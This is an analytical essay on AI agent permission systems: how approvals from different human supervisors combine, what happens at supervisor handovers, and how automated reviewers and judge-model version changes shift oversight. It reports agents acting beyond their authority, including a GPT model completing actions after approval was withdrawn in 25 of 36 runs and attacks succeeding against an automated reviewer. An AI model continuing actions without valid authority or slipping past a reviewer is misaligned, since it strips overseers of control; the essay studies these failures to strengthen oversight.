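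These results are weak evidence that only the physicians could judge skill. With 17 people, the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The people who scored the simulations also belonged to the group that had given the trust ratings, so the two measures weren't fully independent. Physicians' trust correlated even more strongly with experience (0.85), so they may have been judging seniority as much as skill. In permission systems, someone who doesn't know what the supervisor answered can count the files an agent destroyed, which gives a more independent measure.

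Some differences clearly need correcting. *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback* (Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,683 operations at 54 American surgical programmes. Senior surgeons gave male and female trainees similar autonomy, although they rated 17.5% of the men's operations as inexperienced work, compared with 12.1% of the women's. The men therefore got more autonomy relative to their rated performance. The same surgeons scored both autonomy and performance, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a trainee's sex is no reason to give more autonomy for the same performance.

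Kleijer and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from what they call legitimate subjectivity. Experienced supervisors notice different things about a trainee, and conflicting judgements can be valid at once. A judgement becomes biased when something irrelevant to the trainee's readiness affects it, such as appearance or a misleading anecdote. *A Qualitative Systematic Review of the Role of Entrustment* also treats subjectivity as a necessary part of assessing learners in complex settings.

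The distinction is useful, but Kleijer and colleagues offer it as a thought exercise and give no procedure for deciding which kind of judgement a particular supervisor has made.

For permissions, a team can sometimes test which differences to correct by showing supervisors the same anchor action twice with identical facts, once in a confidently worded request and once in a hesitant one. If a supervisor approves only the confident request, the wording has influenced the decision and the team should correct for it. If the supervisor's answer changes when there is no backup, the team should keep that difference.

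### Four ways to combine supervisors

Suppose a team has four supervisors like Colin, who would each lose $400 in an accident, and one like Ruth, who would lose $800. Each supervisor's agent could make one deletion that saves $10 and has a 2% chance of causing an accident. The files might belong to that supervisor, or they might be in a shared database, where an accident would cost the five supervisors a total of $2,400. The expected loss from each shared deletion is $48, but each supervisor considers only their own part of it.

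| Policy | Expected gain, own files | Expected gain, shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each supervisor | $8 | −$152 |
| Adjust everyone to the group average | $2 | −$190 |
| Take the strictest view | $0 | $0 |
| Forbid shared deletions, follow each supervisor otherwise | $8 | $0 |

Following each supervisor works well for their own files. The four supervisors like Colin gain $2 each, and Ruth avoids a bad bet. It fails for the database because the same four approve deletions whose costs fall mostly on other people. Following each supervisor also preserves their mistakes about probability. If the true chance of an accident were 5%, the four would lose an average of $10 on every deletion of their own files.

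Adjusting to the group sets everyone's loss at the average, $480. The expected loss is then $9.60, just under the benefit, so every agent goes ahead, and Ruth's team loses $6 on a deletion she would rightly have refused. A person's potential loss shouldn't be averaged with other people's. Averaging makes more sense for estimates of probability, because five people's experience may be better than one's, provided they don't all share the same blind spot.

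Medical training offers an example of group adjustment with a narrower purpose. *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency* describes a programme at the University of Cincinnati that calculates each trainee's expected rating from the assessor, the rotation and the time of year, then measures how far the actual rating is above or below it. This allows a fairer comparison between trainees with strict and lenient assessors, but it doesn't establish how much independence any of them should have.

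Taking the strictest view prevents the losses on the shared database but gives up every gain on people's own files. It also lets one supervisor's mistake block a safe action. If ten supervisors each mistakenly refuse a safe action 5% of the time, at least one will refuse it about 40% of the time. The policy therefore gets stricter as supervisors join, even if the actions get no more dangerous. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 papers and found that doctors under micromanaging supervisors did less and were poorly prepared to work alone, while those with almost no supervision took on unsafe amounts of responsibility. The strictest view is therefore best used only for actions that could do serious, irreversible harm, or temporarily while somebody checks the facts.

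The combined policy does best in this example because the organisation has put its fixed limit in the right place. If it had also banned people from deleting their own files, the $8 would disappear. Where a loss would fall on customers or other teams, someone with authority over that loss should set the limit, and supervisors' preferences should apply only within it. Claude Code supports centrally managed policies, so an organisation can set these limits itself rather than rely on each developer to write them.

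Kleijer and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour in medicine. One supervisor can decide whether to leave a trainee alone today, because that decision may change tomorrow, but a team should grant lasting privileges. For an agent, Colin could approve a single harmless query to the shared database, but several people would have to agree before the agent could run such queries without asking. Chen and colleagues' projections give some idea of how many. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projected dependability of a trainee's average rating was 0.76 with 20 ratings from five supervisors, 0.80 with 30 from six, and 0.88 with 100 from ten. These figures come from one specialty in one country and measure consistency rather than safety, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first handful of supervisors.

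If the fixed limit on the shared database is an "ask" rule, it has to name the person to ask, or Colin will again be deciding about Ruth's $800.

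## Changing the supervisor

Suppose Colin leaves the company and Ruth takes over his agent. On her first morning, it deletes three old folders without asking, because Colin had approved so many deletions that it stopped asking about them. It then asks whether it may restart a test server, which Colin often refused and Ruth would always allow. According to the log at the end of the month, she approved 50% of the agent's requests, while Colin used to approve 75%. Her manager wants to know what has gone wrong with the agent, although it is the same agent doing the same work.

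Ruth may never notice the deletions. The misleading log can also do harm, because some systems adjust an agent's autonomy according to how often its supervisor corrects it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent earns independence separately for each skill. The agent moves up a level only if it needs fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, its current correction rate is low, and a person authorises the move. It moves down automatically if corrections become too frequent.

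When Ruth replaces Colin, corrections rise and the agent moves down, although its work hasn't changed. That does little harm, because a new supervisor needs the extra questions anyway. If Colin replaced Ruth, corrections would fall, the agent would seem to have improved, and Colin would authorise its promotion. Weber and Taneja want their system to respond differently when the human's methods have changed, when the agent has got worse, and when the scoring criteria have shifted, but they don't explain how it would distinguish a change in the human's methods from a decline in the agent's work.

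### How a new reviewer hid an agent's progress

Records from the company micro1 show how large the effect of a new judge can be, although they contain quality ratings rather than permission decisions. The company uses an AI agent called Zara to interview job candidates by video. Between March and August 2026, the company's trainers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches and rated each interview in nine categories, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito combined the nine ratings into a single index.

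Reviewer A worked on every batch, alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took over roughly half of each later batch. A third person rated part of one batch. In the batches they shared, B's ratings averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The two watched different interviews, so this comparison assumes that B didn't get the worse ones.

B's arrival hid nearly all of Zara's progress. The raw average rating barely rose, by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had rated each interview, the average rose by 0.102 a month, with a standard error of 0.021. Reviewer A's ratings alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. By the batch of 10 August, Zara had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, but B rated 43% of that batch, which lowered its average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13.

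If A had left on the day B arrived, the average would have dropped sharply, and nobody could have told from the ratings alone whether B was stricter than A or Zara had got worse.

A single figure for B's strictness would also have misled the company. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. Yet B reported critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data, in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for A. Within the same batches, the difference was 2.2 percentage points. A new supervisor can therefore refuse more requests than the previous one and still be more lenient about the few most important ones.

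The gap between A and B also changed over time. In the nine batches that both rated, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than chance would readily produce (*p* ≈ 0.01). Measuring the gap once, at the handover, therefore gives a team only a rough guide to its size in the months that follow.

This design can't detect drift that both reviewers share. If A and B had both become more generous over the summer, Zara would have seemed to improve. Zhang and Esposito have some outside evidence that the improvement was real. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But candidates may have become less inclined to complain, and the mix of candidates changed over the same months.

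### What the agent may already do

A handover should follow a fixed order. The team first lists what the agent may do and where each permission came from. The successor then judges some of the old requests that the predecessor handled, and the team estimates how much the two people differ on each kind of action and goes through their disagreements. After that, the successor reauthorises the permissions that should stay. The agent starts out asking for approval more often than it probably needs to, and the team watches the results and withdraws permissions that turn out badly.

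Some of the list is easy to make because the organisation's fixed rules and Colin's saved rules are in settings files. To find the limits that the agent inferred from Colin's answers, the team can run a few hundred past requests through the gateway and note which ones it would now allow without asking. For each permission, the list should show whether it came from the organisation, a "don't ask again", Colin's answers to similar requests, or the designers' initial settings.

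This is much less work if the team has kept a register. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table with one row per workflow. Each row gives the agent's level of autonomy for each kind of action, the person who answers for it, the point where a person can step in, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date. Zeltser warns that without such a record, a team has to reconstruct what its agents may do from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up. Since Colin has left, the team can't draw on his memory.

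The team should also look for rules that name the person who is leaving. If it dealt with Ruth's blind spot by sending `find` deletions to Colin, those deletions may go back to her when he leaves.

The scope of each old approval matters as much as the fact that Colin gave it. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, considers the reverse case, in which an organisation keeps its supervisors and replaces the agent. In one product an approval covers a single tool call, and in another it can cover a category of commands for a whole session, so copying a field marked "approved" from the first to the second would silently widen the permission. Majid's proposed contract ties each approval to the exact action, so if a manager approves an order and the agent then changes the delivery address, the order needs a new approval.

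Majid also covers actions the agent hasn't finished. If an agent sent an order but the connection failed before the reply arrived, the order may have gone through, and a successor who sees no result might let the agent send it again. Majid offers the contract only as a design and reports no implementation or measurements. Still, Ruth needs to know what Colin's agent was in the middle of doing.

She can't rely on the agent to stop by itself. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which the owner withdrew approval or changed the conditions partway through. In 36 such runs, a GPT model completed the action without valid authority 25 times. That number fell to two when the model had a tool for checking the current status. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, not just at the start of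 a task, especially after a handoff. The simplest precaution is to pause Colin's unfinished tasks until Ruth has looked at them.

### Judging the predecessor's requests again

Ruth can judge the same requests as Colin even after he has left, if the log recorded what he saw. She judges a sample of them without knowing his answers, and the team compares the two sets of answers.

Examination boards do the same when new markers take over a test. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied a licensing test for new teachers that combined multiple-choice questions with written answers. The new markers scored the written answers of about 500 earlier candidates, mixed in with the new answers and treated the same way, a method Tate proposed in 1999. Assuming instead that the old and new markers had the same standard produced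 large errors, even though written answers made up only 30% of the total score. Using one new marker per answer gave similar results to using two, so a successor probably needs to judge each old request only once.

Ruth should see the old requests mixed in with current ones, without any sign of how they turned out. The more recent old requests are best, because Colin's standard may have drifted since January.

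The way the team draws the sample can create a false difference between the two supervisors. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which the new markers' scoring appears unchanged, more lenient or stricter depending only on the mix of old scores in the sample. A team that chooses its sample to include plenty of refusals runs the same risk.

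Suppose Colin approved 970 requests and refused 30. Ruth judges all 30 refusals and a random 100 of the approvals. She approves 19 of the requests he refused and refuses 5 of those he approved. Each approval in the sample represents 9.7 in the log, so her 5 refusals represent about 48.5. With this correction, the paired formula gives a gap of ln(48.5/19) = 0.94 logits, which means Ruth is stricter than Colin. The uncorrected counts would give ln(5/19) = −1.34 logits and make her look far more lenient than him.

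The correction leaves a standard error of about 0.5, mostly because the estimate depends on those 5 refusals. With 400 approvals in the sample and refusals at the same rate, the standard error would be about 0.3. Donoghue and Sgammato use a different remedy, comparing old and new scores separately within each original score. This requires a second score from the original period, which few permission logs contain.

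A separate sample should come from the actions the agent ran without asking Colin. He gave no answers on these, so they don't help estimate the gap between him and Ruth, but they show whether she accepts what the agent now does alone. The log of his answers doesn't cover that.

Colleagues who stay can provide another link, for example if Dana judged some requests alongside Colin last spring and judges others alongside Ruth now. This works only if Dana's standard hasn't changed since spring. Having Dana judge a few anchor actions again would test this.

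### A gap for each kind of action

A small difference between two supervisors' approval rates can change what an agent does if the rates fall on either side of a cut-off. Suppose Dana takes over Amir's agent, which acts alone when the predicted probability of approval is at least 90%. Amir approves 88% of file reads, so the agent asks him about every one. Dana would approve 95%, so a prediction based on her decisions would let the agent read files without asking. If nobody updates the prediction, it will keep asking her about every file read.

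In the opposite handover, Amir would inherit an agent that reads files without asking, including the 12% of reads that he would refuse.

A single correction for all actions would be wrong for both reading and publishing. The rater model estimated that Dana was 0.28 logits stricter than Amir across reading, deleting and publishing combined. Applying that difference to Amir's 88% approval rate for file reads gives 85%, so the agent would keep asking before it reads files. Applying it to his 73% approval rate for publishing gives 67%, but Dana approves only 27% of publishing requests.

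If the team had estimated the correction from reading and deleting alone, where Dana is about one logit more lenient than Amir, the predicted chance that she would approve publishing a report would have been 88%, just below the cut-off. For a slightly safer kind of report, which Amir approves 80% of the time, the prediction would have been 91%, and the agent would have published without asking. Dana is stricter than Amir about publishing, and if the gap is the same for these safer reports as for the others, she would approve only about 35% of them.

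Even with the right correction, the data don't establish that the agent has put Dana and Amir on the correct sides of the cut-off. If Dana's 95% comes from 100 file reads, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 98%. Amir's runs from about 80% to 93%. Both intervals include the cut-off. A cautious team would let the agent act alone only when the lower end of the interval is above 90%, which would take about 140 file reads at Dana's rate.

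Sunkavalli tested how much a single correction improves language models' essay marking. Without correction, the models' typical error against human scores was 191 points on a scale of 1,000. Shifting each model's scores by its average difference from the human scores on 10 essays cut the error to 167, and using 100 essays cut it to 160. Ten essays were enough to remove most of a model's general strictness, but using more did not remove its differences from human scores on particular essays.

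People have to resolve the disagreements between Ruth and Colin. For each kind of action on which the two often disagree, the team should find out whether they differ over likelihood, stakes or authority. If Colin still answers email, it is worth asking him why he approved an action. The team should also test Ruth with planted dangerous requests, because she has blind spots of her own.

### Renewing permissions

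Making Ruth responsible for the agent doesn't mean that she has agreed to what it may do. In Microsoft's identity-management product Entra, for example, each agent should have a human sponsor who is responsible for its access. If the sponsor leaves, Entra passes the job to that person's manager, according to *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Companies can automate three tasks for this transfer: an email to the manager, an email to any cosponsors, and the transfer itself. Microsoft warns in *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* that without these tasks, the transfer happens silently. None of the three makes the manager review the agent's permissions.

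Expiry dates help because forgotten permissions then end on their own. Entra can put an end date on an agent's access, and extending that access requires a new approval. Microsoft (2026) told users in May that organisations could also require sponsors to re-verify their agents periodically, but that this still had to be done manually.

An expiry date protects Ruth only if she thinks about the renewal. If 40 permissions expire in her first week, she will probably renew them all in one sitting. It is better to end permissions for irreversible actions immediately and spread the other expiry dates over a month or two. Before each renewal, she should see what the agent recently did with the permission, such as the last 20 folders it deleted. The register should then record her name and the renewal date in place of Colin's entry.

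Permissions that cover the shared database aren't Ruth's to renew, just as they weren't Colin's to give.

### Keep, reset or transfer part

A team can keep Colin's limits and let Ruth correct them, reset the agent so that it asks about everything, or keep some of his limits and drop others. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 actions a month, asking about 100 and running 900 alone. Ruth would refuse 40 of those 900: 36 of the 200 deletions and other changes that are hard to undo, and 4 of the 700 file reads and test runs. If the team keeps only some limits, the agent still runs the 700 alone but asks about the 200.

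| Choice | Questions in the first month | Unwanted actions that run without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 40 |
| Reset | 1,000 | 0 |
| Transfer part | 300 | 4 |

A reset is safest if Ruth reads 1,000 prompts as carefully as she would read 300, though it asks her 700 extra questions. But suppose she misses half of the 40 unwanted actions among 1,000 prompts, and a quarter of the 36 among 300. The reset then lets 20 unwanted actions through, while partial transfer lets through 13, counting the four that she never sees. The agent would also learn from whatever she approved by mistake.

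Partial transfer depends on knowing which kinds of action are safe to keep. If Ruth judges 60 of the 700 reads and test runs and refuses none, her true refusal rate could still be as high as 5%, or 35 refusals a month. That may be acceptable for reading files inside the project, where a mistake does little harm, but 60 approvals would not be enough for deletions.

A rater model allows a more selective transfer. It estimates the risk of each kind of action and the severity of each supervisor, so the team can keep the risks and replace Colin's severity with Ruth's. The team can add separate terms for kinds of action where the gap between the two supervisors differs from their usual gap. It has to estimate the risks from other supervisors' answers or from outcomes, as well as from Colin's answers.

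Colin's answers will soon stop being useful. In the data-sharing study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, other people's answers added almost nothing once a person had a history of their own. A predecessor's answers are probably a better guide than a stranger's because they concern the same project, but they too should count for less as Ruth's accumulate.

Sometimes one of the simpler choices is right. If Ruth is covering a two-week holiday, it is enough to keep Colin's limits and suspend the agent's permission to take irreversible actions alone. If Colin approved everything by default, his record contains little worth transferring, and the team should reset the limits.

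### The first weeks

The agent should start with a stricter cut-off than it will need later. It might act alone only when it predicts at least a 97% chance of approval, then lower the cut-off to 90% for each kind of action as Ruth's own answers come in. It should also continue the random spot checks on actions it would otherwise run alone.

If she refuses too many of these spot checks, the agent should go back to asking about that kind of action at once, without waiting for a meeting. In Weber and Taneja's design, it then needs new human authorisation to regain the level. Rolling back should never restore Colin's limits, which may be more permissive than the ones that just failed.

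Few refusals aren't proof of success, since Ruth may have stopped checking, and Weber and Taneja too recommend planting occasional known errors.

How often the team should repeat all this depends on how quickly things change. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks without new ratings, uncertainty about Zara would be as large as the biggest effect they had seen from a software release. The 95% interval ran from 1 to 21 weeks, so the estimate is too imprecise to copy, but a handover check from last year is surely out of date.

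### An automated reviewer takes over

When a user of Claude Code switches to auto mode, a program replaces a person as supervisor. The program may apply a very different standard. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked most of the dangerous commands that human testers approved. Someone comparing the logs from before and after such a switch might conclude that the agent had suddenly become reckless.

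Some of the old supervisor's rules carry over after the switch. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply, and they take effect before the automated reviewer checks the action. Narrow allow rules, such as one for running a code formatter, also carry over. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that would let an agent run any code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass the reviewer.

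Ruth's old rule allowing all Python programs therefore no longer applies, but it is still in her settings file. Anthropic notes that such rules take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A team that regards the move to auto mode as a clean break should delete them.

Anthropic also concedes that its list of overly broad rules can't be complete. A rule for a team's own script might look narrow and carry over, even if the script runs any file the agent gives it, so the team still has to read the rules itself.

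Control can return to the person in the middle of a session. Claude Code goes back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total. So one session's log may contain decisions from two supervisors with different standards, and a learner that doesn't record who made each decision will average their standards.

### New versions of the same reviewer

Updating an automated reviewer also changes the supervisor, even if its name stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer language models as essay markers and found that severity differed within every pair. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was then 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its pupils' marks drop sharply even if their work had not changed.

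More than severity can change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

| What changes | Example with permission requests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The overall level of the scores | The new version is equally stricter about everything | Adjust the cut-off |
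| The order of the cases | It now rates publishing as riskier than deleting | Have it judge the old cases again |
| The ability to tell cases apart | It gives nearly every request the same score | Don't use it |

Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Even so, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, although ties and variation between runs may explain some of that. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen test proposals, but much less so on the wider set, where the difference could have been due to chance.

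Mistral Small 3.2 had largely lost the ability to tell proposals apart. It gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. It still wrote sensible criticisms specific to each proposal, so someone who spot-checked its explanations would have found nothing wrong. The same model could still tell good from bad in code reviews, so a team has to test a new version on the kind of request it will judge.

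Giving the old and new versions the same background facts barely reduced the differences between them. A single rule for converting old scores to new ones could correct the average, but it removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals. Dana and Amir had the same problem with publishing, but here it arises between two versions of one program.

Anchor actions are the obvious test, as they are for drift in a person. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitor that regularly inserts a fixed item with a recorded human score among the live ones. Zhang and Yang suggest collecting about 200 anchor judgements before a switch, enough to decide which of the three remedies applies. They chose the test's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the test then gave the right diagnosis for two further pairs of models.

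In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays scored by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Detecting a shift in permission decisions will take more examples, because a yes or no contains less information than a mark out of 1,000. But an automated reviewer can answer hundreds of anchors in minutes without getting tired, and the team can run the old and new versions side by side on the same live requests, which few human handovers allow.

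Published test results for a reviewer also apply only to the version tested. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model working under Codex's automated reviewer. By the time Anthropic published the figure, OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer, and Anthropic warned in a footnote that the result might no longer hold.

The old version may not be available for comparison later. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4, and all 12 regular test essays were then refused. A team should therefore save the current reviewer's answers to its anchors before the provider announces a replacement.
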